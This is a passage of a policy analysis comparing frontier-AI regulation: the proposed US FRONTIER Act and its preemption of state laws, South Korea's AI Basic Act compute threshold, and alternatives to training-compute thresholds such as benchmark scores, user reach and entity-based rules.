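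The Under Secretary would have more freedom over developers' duties. Within 180 days of enactment, the office would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and explain which changes to a model are substantial enough to require a new transparency report. Until it did, developers would know roughly what their frameworks had to cover, but not the minimum requirements they had to meet.

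### Judging whether a model is safe enough

The bill would require much more of the very largest developers than the state laws do. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the federal verifier would report at least every six months on whether the framework and the company's safety measures were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

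That standard is very vague. A developer might believe that its model will speed up cancer research and has a one in 10,000 chance of helping somebody start a pandemic. The bill doesn't explain how to weigh the benefit against the risk, and nobody can measure the risk well, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The developer would at least hear the verifier's view and have 14 days to respond by describing what it had done or intended to do. The bill doesn't authorize a fine merely because a verifier finds the safety measures inadequate.

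A separate section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" restricts this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The risk must therefore be present or impending, but the disaster need not be. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary suspend any model that currently carried such a risk, including one that a verifier had found acceptable because its benefits were greater. However, this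 section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. Developers would know which procedure to expect, and could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order.

The federal bill would also make more incidents reportable than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, while the federal bill counts any loss of control, although it doesn't define the term. Under it, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that it didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, if the model involved was above the compute threshold.

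The US Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation of the reporting and framework duties, with each day counting as a separate violation. A framework published 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, while the maximum for a violation in California is $1 million. State attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal Act too, but a federal lawsuit would put theirs on hold.

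### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Unlike the ban in the June draft, this one has no expiry date, but it covers fewer subjects. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas.

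The word "new" is hard to interpret. It might refer to obligations that states create after the federal Act, which would leave SB 53 in force, or to obligations that go beyond the federal ones. Under the second reading, Illinois might still demand its own copy of an incident report, because its 72-hour reporting deadline matches the federal one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a third reading, in which the clause targets all three existing state laws. A judge might consider the summary but would have to start from the text, where the word "enforce" supports the sponsors' reading and "new" weighs against it. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the three statutes in the bill.

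The bill would also leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Its ban on state laws has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its incident reporting system. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and immediately displaced SB 53, no statute would require a Californian developer to have a framework until 1 March 2028, and the federal reporting system might not exist until 28 August 2027. Most companies would probably keep the framework they had already published, but no state could fine them for ignoring it during that year.

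The ban also protects AI developers in general, while the federal duties that replace the state laws begin at 10^26. A state therefore could not require safety reports from the developer of a smaller model with dangerous biological abilities, even though federal law would require nothing from that developer.

### One national rule, or state laws until there is one

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors say the bill would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard". The best argument for a national standard is that a developer trains one model and releases it to the whole country, and a pandemic started with that model's help would spread across state borders. Californian legislators write rules that affect people in Texas, who cannot vote them out. The federal government also has better intelligence about foreign threats than any state office.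 A single federal law would also remove the risk that the three state laws diverge.

Supporters of state laws can accept nearly all of this and still object to preemption before a federal standard is working. Congress has not enacted a frontier law, so banning the states' frontier laws without replacing them would leave the public with voluntary promises. Federal law can set a minimum and let states go further, as the Center for American Progress says the Clean Air Act does. Congress can also learn from state experiments. The FRONTIER Act takes its compute threshold, its frameworks and much of its audit requirement from the kind of state law it would displace.

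A minimum standard would not give developers the single rule they want, since any state could add to it. But the argument that state duties should not end before federal ones begin seems right. Congress could easily meet this condition by letting each state duty lapse on the day the matching federal duty begins, which would preserve a single national rule without the year's gap. Some developers appear willing to accept both state and federal rules for now. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in September that OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements while also supporting state legislation.

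### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act made little progress before the elections. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted to add language on containing AI (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the chance to act before the elections had essentially gone.

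On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. They reportedly plan many bills on AI and data centres once they take control in January 2027 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicted that within a few months Congress would pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a presidential veto to push Congress towards lighter rules.

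The likely vote counts favour Londono unless Trump changes his mind. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 members of the House. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill anyway, because the defeat could turn him against his advisers and because AI companies are softening their opposition. That is possible, but too uncertain for a developer to base a compliance budget on.

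Narrower preemption would also change what developers gain. As its sponsors read it, the FRONTIER Act would replace three sets of state duties with one federal set. With the kind of bill Hashim expects, developers might need federal approval for a model and still be subject to some states' laws.

Unless H.R. 9925 becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

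## South Korea: a threshold set by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is a single national law with duties for frontier developers. The US Congress has failed to pass such a law. Much of the Act promotes the Korean AI industry, but Article 32 requires safety measures for AI trained with a very large amount of compute. The Act leaves the amount to a presidential decree, a form of secondary legislation that the government can change without a vote in the National Assembly.

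*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called the safety duty a world first. South Korea may have been the first individual country to bring such a duty into force, but the EU's rules had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January.

### Four layers of rules

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy of documents, each adding detail to the one above it. For the most capable models, the documents have the following roles.

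| Layer | Who issues it | What it settles | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Companies must manage the risks of AI above a compute level | Yes |
| Decree | President | The compute level and further conditions | Yes |
| Notice | Ministry of Science and ICT | How to count compute and when to report incidents | Yes, once final |
| Guidelines | Ministry of Science and ICT | Checklists, examples and forms | No |

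The decree sets the level at 10^26 FLOP. According to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission from a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, a company has the safety duties only if its AI meets all of these conditions:

- its cumulative training compute is at or above 10^26 FLOP;
- its developer built it, and someone operates it, with the most advanced AI technology;
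- it could have a "widespread and significant impact" on people's lives, bodily safety and basic rights.

The second and third conditions make the class narrower than California's, where exceeding 10^26 operations is enough, and also make it harder to tell which systems belong to it. A developer can count its own operations, but whether its technology is among the most advanced depends on what its rivals are using. The risk condition does not specify how widespread or significant the impact must be.

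Lawyers and lobbyists have described the test inconsistently. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) treats any system at or above 10^26 as covered. BSA's submission lists three conditions but later says the same as Cooley. An early draft of the notice, as Baker Botts summarised it, covered systems above the compute level *or* otherwise designated as frontier or high-risk. The reading that requires more than compute has better support. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from November 2025, explains that the decree adds risk factors even for systems that reach the threshold. A cautious developer would still prepare for the duties at 10^26, since it can't be sure how the ministry will apply the other conditions.

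The English version of that press release also mistakenly gives the threshold in operations "per second", a measure of hardware speed, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* repeats the error. The ministry calls the figure "cumulative", which shows that it meant the total used in training.

### Who is covered, and what they must do

The Act applies to "AI business operators". Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) explains that these include companies that develop AI and companies that use it to provide products or services. AI used solely for national defence or security is exempt. Foreign companies may have to appoint a representative in South Korea. Under the draft decree, a company met the criteria for this if it had annual sales of at least 1 trillion won, AI service sales of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day, or if the government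 had requested data from it after an incident.

Under Article 32, a covered company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's life cycle. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. The article doesn't prescribe particular tests. Schwab and colleagues, whose survey includes South Korea, found that no jurisdiction they studied outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

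The ministry's draft notice, on which BSA commented in August 2026, would add deadlines for reporting incidents. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within another seven days, and explain the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a recurrence within 15 days of the first report.

BSA wants more time, but its better argument is that companies may not know which incidents to report. The draft notice defines an incident partly as a "risk" that has materialised, and its definition of risk includes the infringement of fundamental rights, which under South Korea's constitution include privacy, honour and property. Read literally, the notice could require a report within a day when a malfunctioning chatbot reveals one customer's address. BSA warns that companies might respond by identifying fewer risks, so that fewer events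 count as incidents. It proposes limiting reports to specified harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage. That would make the duty clearer, but the ministry would receive fewer reports of incidents that nearly caused such harm.

The draft also gives the full safety duties to a company that brings someone else's AI into the covered class through a "substantial modification", a term it doesn't define. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. If the model also meets the other conditions, the second company must assess risks across the whole life cycle, including the original training, while the first has no duties under Article 32. BSA objects that the second company may have no access to the original training data or test results. BSA would limit that company's duties to risks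 from its own changes, but then nobody would have a duty to assess the rest of the model.

Few companies would pass the compute threshold by fine-tuning a model. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. The other conditions are a more realistic concern for small companies. If a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP stayed outside the class because its safeguards kept the risk low, a customer could remove those safeguards with very little compute and arguably bring the model into the class.

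It is also unclear whether the duties apply to models or to systems. The Act's definition of an AI system is close to the OECD's, and the ministry's press release describes the threshold as applying to systems, although only models have training compute. BSA wants the ministry to confirm that the duties apply to models. A model's developer could then do a single assessment of the risks shared by every product built on that model.

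### A year without fines

The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year on fines, so it will last until at least 22 January 2027. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the government is generally deferring investigations as well as fines, except in cases of serious harm.

The ministry said the delay would help the new system start smoothly and give companies time to prepare. The president signed the decree on 21 January, one day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. Companies had seen drafts since September 2025 but could not be sure of the final wording, so they needed the time. The ministry also planned to help pay for certification and impact assessments, and to set up a support centre to answer questions about the Act.

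The fines are small. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) puts the maximum at 30 million won, about $20,000, and explains that a company that breaches the duties for "high-impact" AI, a separate class, is fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The order would matter far more than the fine to a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised South Korea for putting guidance ahead of punishment in the first year, and called the Act a useful reference for other countries (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS belongs to BSA and benefits from lenient enforcement, but the approach does spare companies a penalty for misreading a new law. However, a year with few investigations produces few enforcement decisions, which show companies how a regulator interprets vague terms. A company could reach the end of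 the grace period still unsure what "most advanced" means.

### Is anyone in the class?

The government promised the "minimum necessary regulation" when it presented its first draft in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The newspaper reported that no Korean or foreign model met the 10^26 standard at the time, but the government expected some to meet it soon.

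That count of zero is doubtful if it refers to compute alone, since Epoch AI's estimates already put Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above the threshold. The government may have wanted confirmation from the developers, or may not have known about the estimates. The number of models at this scale has probably grown a lot since then, as Epoch AI expected. None of their developers is likely to be Korean. Schwab and colleagues included only jurisdictions where, by published estimates, no local developer had trained a model above California's threshold by 30 July 2026, and they included South Korea.

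Civil society groups had called the regulation "virtually non-existent" in November 2025. One of their main criticisms was that the class of models subject to safety duties was too narrow, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). If no model met the conditions, the safety duties in Article 32 would protect no one in practice.

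The government answered that models would soon reach the threshold and that the figure followed international practice. Asia Business Daily traced the figure to a US national security memorandum, and the November press release cited California's law, which Governor Newsom had signed three weeks after South Korea published its first draft. The prediction about compute has held up well, but it only partly answers the critics, because a model above 10^26 can still fall outside the class if the ministry decides it doesn't meet the other conditions. The figure's use abroad is also weak evidence that it suits South Korea, which has to deal with the risks of models built elsewhere.

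### What worries smaller companies

A Korean start-up is very unlikely to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. It is usually more uncertain about whether its system counts as high-impact AI, which the Act defines by use. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas of use, including energy, health care, school assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans. To qualify, a system must also have the potential to significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights.

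Suppose a small South Korean company sells software that sorts job applications by applicants' languages. Recruitment is on the list of high-impact areas, but it isn't obvious that this sorting significantly affects anyone's rights. If it does, the company needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, user protections, human oversight, and records kept for five years. The Stimson Center points out that a system could also be both high-impact and above the compute threshold, and would then be subject to two sets of duties.

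Industry groups complained about such terms before the Act took effect. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, asked for more precise definitions in the decree, and BSA (2025) asked the ministry to suspend companies' obligations. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that the definitions were broad enough to include ordinary tools. This is compatible with the civil society complaint, because a law's frontier class can be nearly empty while its other rules still burden many companies.

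The government has mainly responded by offering more guidance. A company can ask the ministry whether its product is high-impact and should get an answer within 30 days, or 60 if the ministry extends the deadline. In September 2026 the government also began revising its guidelines to make the criteria more specific and reduce uncertainty, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that South Korea needed to develop AI responsibly rather than slow down.

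The procedure gives the Seoul company an answer about one product, which a broad definition cannot do, but it is slow for a company that changes its software every week. Complaints continued at an event in Seoul on 16 November, where critics said it was still unclear who owed which duties. They also said there was no adequate procedure for deciding who was responsible when an AI acted by itself and caused an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

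### How quickly the line can move

The government has already amended the decree once. The ministry published its proposal on 21 May 2026, and the changes were due to take effect on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The changes covered matters such as public procurement and which groups count as disadvantaged in their access to AI. The compute threshold was still 10^26 in August, but the government could change it by the same procedure.

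This speed would be useful if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, because the government could lower the threshold in a few months. Under the proposed US FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a federal official could only raise the threshold. The South Korean government could also raise its threshold if the class came to include many models well behind the frontier, or rewrite the conditions if they excluded every model.

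Training a model may take longer than two months, so the threshold could change during a training run. For example, a company might start a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in April and expect to finish in August. In May, the ministry proposes lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 from July. The run was well below the threshold when the company chose the model's size, but it will now finish above it. The company can reduce this risk by preparing for a lower threshold from the start, but it may then pay for safety work that the law never requires. The change would not need a vote in the National Assembly, so watching the legislature would not help the company avoid the problem.

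The ministry could also change who is covered without changing the threshold. Under its draft notice, all training-related computation counts, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but a company may exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on its final training run and 2 × 10^25 on experiments it abandons, its total exceeds the threshold only if the experiments count. Those experiments may have taught the engineers which methods to avoid, and it is unclear from the notice whether that is a substantial contribution.

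More changes are likely. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group to review the Act, and BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion. BSA wants the ministry to delay the notice so that companies don't build reporting systems for rules that may soon change. A delay would save companies that expense but leave developers with a legal duty and no binding explanation of how to meet it.

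A threshold written into the Act might not have been much more stable. The National Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, more than three weeks before the Act took effect. Its members introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety. A developer below the 10^26 threshold could then face new duties even if the decree never changed. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*), so the next set of AI rules will probably go into the Act.

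## The same models under each law, and the alternatives to counting compute

The EU, California and South Korea all count training compute, and California and South Korea use the same threshold. The results still differ because each law attaches other conditions to its threshold. Applying all three laws to the same models shows where they disagree and where they miss a model they were probably meant to cover.

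### Six models under three laws

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published both of the numbers that the usual formula needs. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the model took

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a tenth as much.

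The leading American developers rarely publish such numbers now, so the example from 2026 is again Trinity Large. DeepSeek made the small model in the table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Alibaba trained the original Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then used very little additional compute to fine-tune it on text written by the much larger R1.

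The single-task model is hypothetical. It has 500 billion parameters, is trained on 70 trillion tokens consisting only of protein sequences, and only designs proteins. Grok-3 is the example of a model above every threshold, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its compute.

| Model | Active parameters × tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU: general-purpose? | EU: presumed systemic risk? | California: frontier model? | South Korea: enough compute? |
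|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | Not published | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion × 18 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion × 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No | No |
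| Protein designer (invented) | 500 billion × 70 trillion | 2.1 × 10^26 | No | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column covers only one of the three conditions in South Korea's decree. The other two concern how advanced the technology is and how much it could affect people.

The EU's AI Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B matches the most advanced models but makes no such presumption about DeepSeek-V3, which appears to be more capable. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) reports results for 33 models on four tests, and DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on all four. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, for instance, DeepSeek-V3 answered 66 percent of the questions correctly and Llama answered 45 percent. By December 2026 both are far behind the frontier, so Meta would have good grounds for rebutting the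 presumption. It would have to argue from what the model can do, because the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for leaving the upper tier.

The distilled Qwen model is subject to the EU's lighter duties and to none in California or South Korea. In tests by Burden and colleagues, it scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a twenty-fifth of the compute. If Llama's abilities justify scrutiny, so do the smaller model's, though its higher score doesn't show that it is dangerous. DeepSeek, whose fine-tuning gave the model many of those abilities, would not normally count as its provider in the EU, because the fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

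The omission of the protein designer is more worrying, because a model that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin. California's law is meant to reduce catastrophic risks of this sort, but it covers only models designed for general use, as does the EU's chapter on models. President Biden's revoked order dealt with the problem through a lower threshold for biological models. South Korea's rules could cover the protein designer, because none of their three conditions requires a model to be general-purpose.

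Under California's definition, Grok-3 will remain a frontier model however far it falls behind newer models, because the status does not expire. This places little burden on its developer, since the main publishing duties arise when a company releases a new model. South Korea's requirement of advanced technology may already exclude a model this old.

### Why compute and capability come apart

Better algorithms and data let developers get more from each operation, as DeepSeek-V3's results illustrate. These gains build up every year, so a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in 2026 should be far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, although the EU's presumption applies to neither. According to a study of compute thresholds published by the Joint Research Centre, developers have usually put the compute they save into larger training runs. The largest runs have therefore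 tended to stay near the frontier, while models below a fixed threshold have kept improving.

Distillation widens the gap for small models. The Joint Research Centre study gives an example from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80 percent right, but fine-tuning on good artificial data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent, for about 2 percent more compute. Small models trained this way still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, so a high score on one test can exaggerate what they can do.

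The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including any answers the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. This exclusion is easy to defend, because without it any model distilled from Llama 3.1 405B would start at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and even one with a billion parameters would be presumed to have systemic risk. But it also allows a small model to gain abilities that its compute figure barely reflects.

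Reinforcement learning has changed how developers use their compute. A model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. This usually follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Joint Research Centre study estimates that supervised fine-tuning, a common step after pre-training, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of the pre-training compute. By early 2025, DeepSeek was using about 20 percent of R1's compute for the later stages, and reasoning improved far more than that share would suggest.

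All the laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so a developer can't use it to hide compute. But an operation used in reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning more than one used in pre-training, and a single total doesn't show how many went to each. Caputo (2025) saw serious consequences for rules that assume pre-training will remain the main source of progress, because regulators had expected to forecast a model's abilities from the resources that went into it.

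The compute a model uses to answer doesn't count. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it replies and does better when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and that o3-mini matched the full o1 a few months later. In the table by Hobbhahn and colleagues, o3-mini ranks first of the 33 models and o1-mini third. A customer can also run hundreds of small models together on one job. Together they may be able to do things no single model could, but each model's training compute stays the same.

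People also disagree about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice if a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. They also ask about a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a second model below the threshold. The European Commission has settled some similar questions. A provider may leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. But if it averages the parameters of two models that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, it must count both, which puts the result above 10^25 FLOP even if it is hardly better than either original.

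California and South Korea leave more of these questions open, so the same training run could be above 10^26 in one and below it in the other, depending on how each treats artificial data.

### The case for counting anyway

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. Compute can serve as a first filter without measuring danger accurately, as long as it selects a manageable group of models that includes the dangerous ones. A regulator can then examine that group properly.

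Compute's clearest advantage is that developers can predict it before training. The Joint Research Centre study estimates that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will pass a threshold, because it has already reserved the chips. Nobody can test a model or count its users before it exists. Few other measures would therefore work for a law that must apply during training, when a developer might lose control of a model or have it stolen.

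Compute is also fairly hard to dispute, because it can be calculated in two ways, from a formula or from chip records. The Joint Research Centre study recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the formula gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the chip records give 1.4 × 10^25, the mean is 1.06 × 10^25, just above the EU's line. The Commission instead lets providers choose either method, so this developer could use the lower figure if it honestly thought that figure was accurate to within 30 percent.

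Regulators can also look for false reports. Cloud companies know roughly how much compute their customers use, and a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute is clearly worth investigating. DeepSeek-V3 would have met that description, so efficient developers with honest records are likely to be questioned too.

The Joint Research Centre study concludes that thresholds should pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of ability over time. This is a sensible limit on what compute can do, but o1-mini and o3-mini show that some of the most capable models may be small. Their developer, OpenAI, was also training some of the largest models, so a compute threshold would have identified the company but missed some of its most capable models. How much this matters depends on whether a law's duties apply to each model or to the whole company.

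### Measuring capability directly

The AI Act's underlying test for the upper tier is capability, and compute is only a proxy for it. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act's rules for models. In one, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a six-step method for measuring capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

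1. The regulator chooses benchmarks that are widely accepted, diverse and cheap to run. It rejects any that have become too easy, meaning that the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. The demonstration uses MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), the top level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming).
2. It runs a wide range of models, from weak to strong, on all the benchmarks.
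3. It puts the results on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. In the demonstration, this sum accounts for 69 percent of the variation among the models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of general capability.
4. It uses the weights to score any new model.
5. It picks a reference model, whose score becomes the threshold.
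6. It updates the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the demonstration gives this formula:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

DeepSeek-V3's results of 0.763, 0.551, 0.662 and 0.884 give it a score of 1.81. Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.51. GPT-4o, the reference model in the demonstration, scores 0.99, so DeepSeek-V3 would be in the upper tier and Llama would not.

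Developers of weak models would not have to run every test. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and a second check uses cut-offs of 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH. These cut-offs need careful drafting, because it isn't clear from the proposal whether failing one of the two in the second check is enough to end the process. Llama scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-diamond, below the cut-off, and 45.2 percent on MATH, just above it.

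The best argument for this method is that it measures capability, which is what the Act is about. The score reflects gains from better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning. The ranking is also fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four benchmarks, the new ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.91 with the old one, where 1 would mean no change.

A stable ranking doesn't determine where to set the threshold, however. Nine of the 33 models match or exceed GPT-4o, but only two match or exceed o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, and by July 2025 they already thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic than GPT-4o. A developer planning a model for the following year would have to guess both the model's score and the reference model.

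Results also depend heavily on how the tests are run. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching the limit on answer length before it had finished. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, appears to have done better than DeepSeek-V3 on the hardest mathematics, but this is almost certainly an error or a statistical estimate of a missing result. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept and say that a real one would need much more rigour. But R1's result also suggests that a developer that wanted a low score could easily cheat by setting a short limit on answers.

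They propose several defences. The regulator would specify the test conditions, and developers could not train on the test questions. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same method, its result would prevail. Developers also want customers to see high scores, which discourages deliberate failure, though this deterrent is weakest for models they never sell.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a deeper objection to laws that take effect once a model shows a dangerous ability. The public depends on developers to look for such abilities, but a company that takes on new duties when it finds one has a reason not to look. General benchmarks partly avoid this problem because companies already run them for marketing. But they are a poor measure of particular dangers, because a model can be excellent at coding and school mathematics without knowing much about pathogens.

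### Counting users

A model doesn't have to be advanced to affect a whole society. If millions of people ask the same chatbot about politics, a slight bias in its answers could shift public opinion, although no single conversation would matter much. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the number of people who interact directly with a model as one factor in deciding whether it belongs in the EU's upper tier. Reading an article that a model wrote would not count, because if it did, almost everyone on the internet would be a user of every major model.

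Each month, any company that gives people access to a model would report how many users had sent it more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect the duty to report to begin at thousands of users, which would involve hundreds of companies. The number of users would count towards systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions.

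A developer that counts only its own customers can miss people who use its model through other businesses. Suppose Halden, the invented Rotterdam company, sells access to its model to 400 businesses, one of which runs a homework app with 3 million users. Halden's records show 400 users. Under the proposal, the app company would also report its users, so the regulator would see the 3 million. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues think this would have a negligible effect. They reject opinion surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using, and they reject download counts because these measure popularity, not use.

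Companies mostly have user counts already, and these are easier to explain to the public than 10^25 operations. Counting users also fits the AI Act, which mentions reach in its definition of systemic risk. The main weakness is that reach has little to do with the dangers that frontier laws were written for. One person with a capable model could start a pandemic, and Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. They argue that the harms from reach are less severe but almost certainly happening now.

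A user count is also hard to predict, and it is only available after release, too late to determine which duties apply to training or release. Halden might approach the upper tier in September because a customer's app became popular, then fall well below it by the summer holidays. The frontier tier's duties would also suit widely used models badly. Protecting a model against theft does not reduce political bias, and a small company with one popular product may be unable to afford it. A separate, lighter set of duties for widely used models would make more sense than adding those models to the frontier tier.

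### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop classifying models and instead apply frontier rules to large developers. Their illustrative text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that a legislature could choose a different amount, or count only spending on compute.

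Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are much more like banks than drug companies. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, which works because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky.

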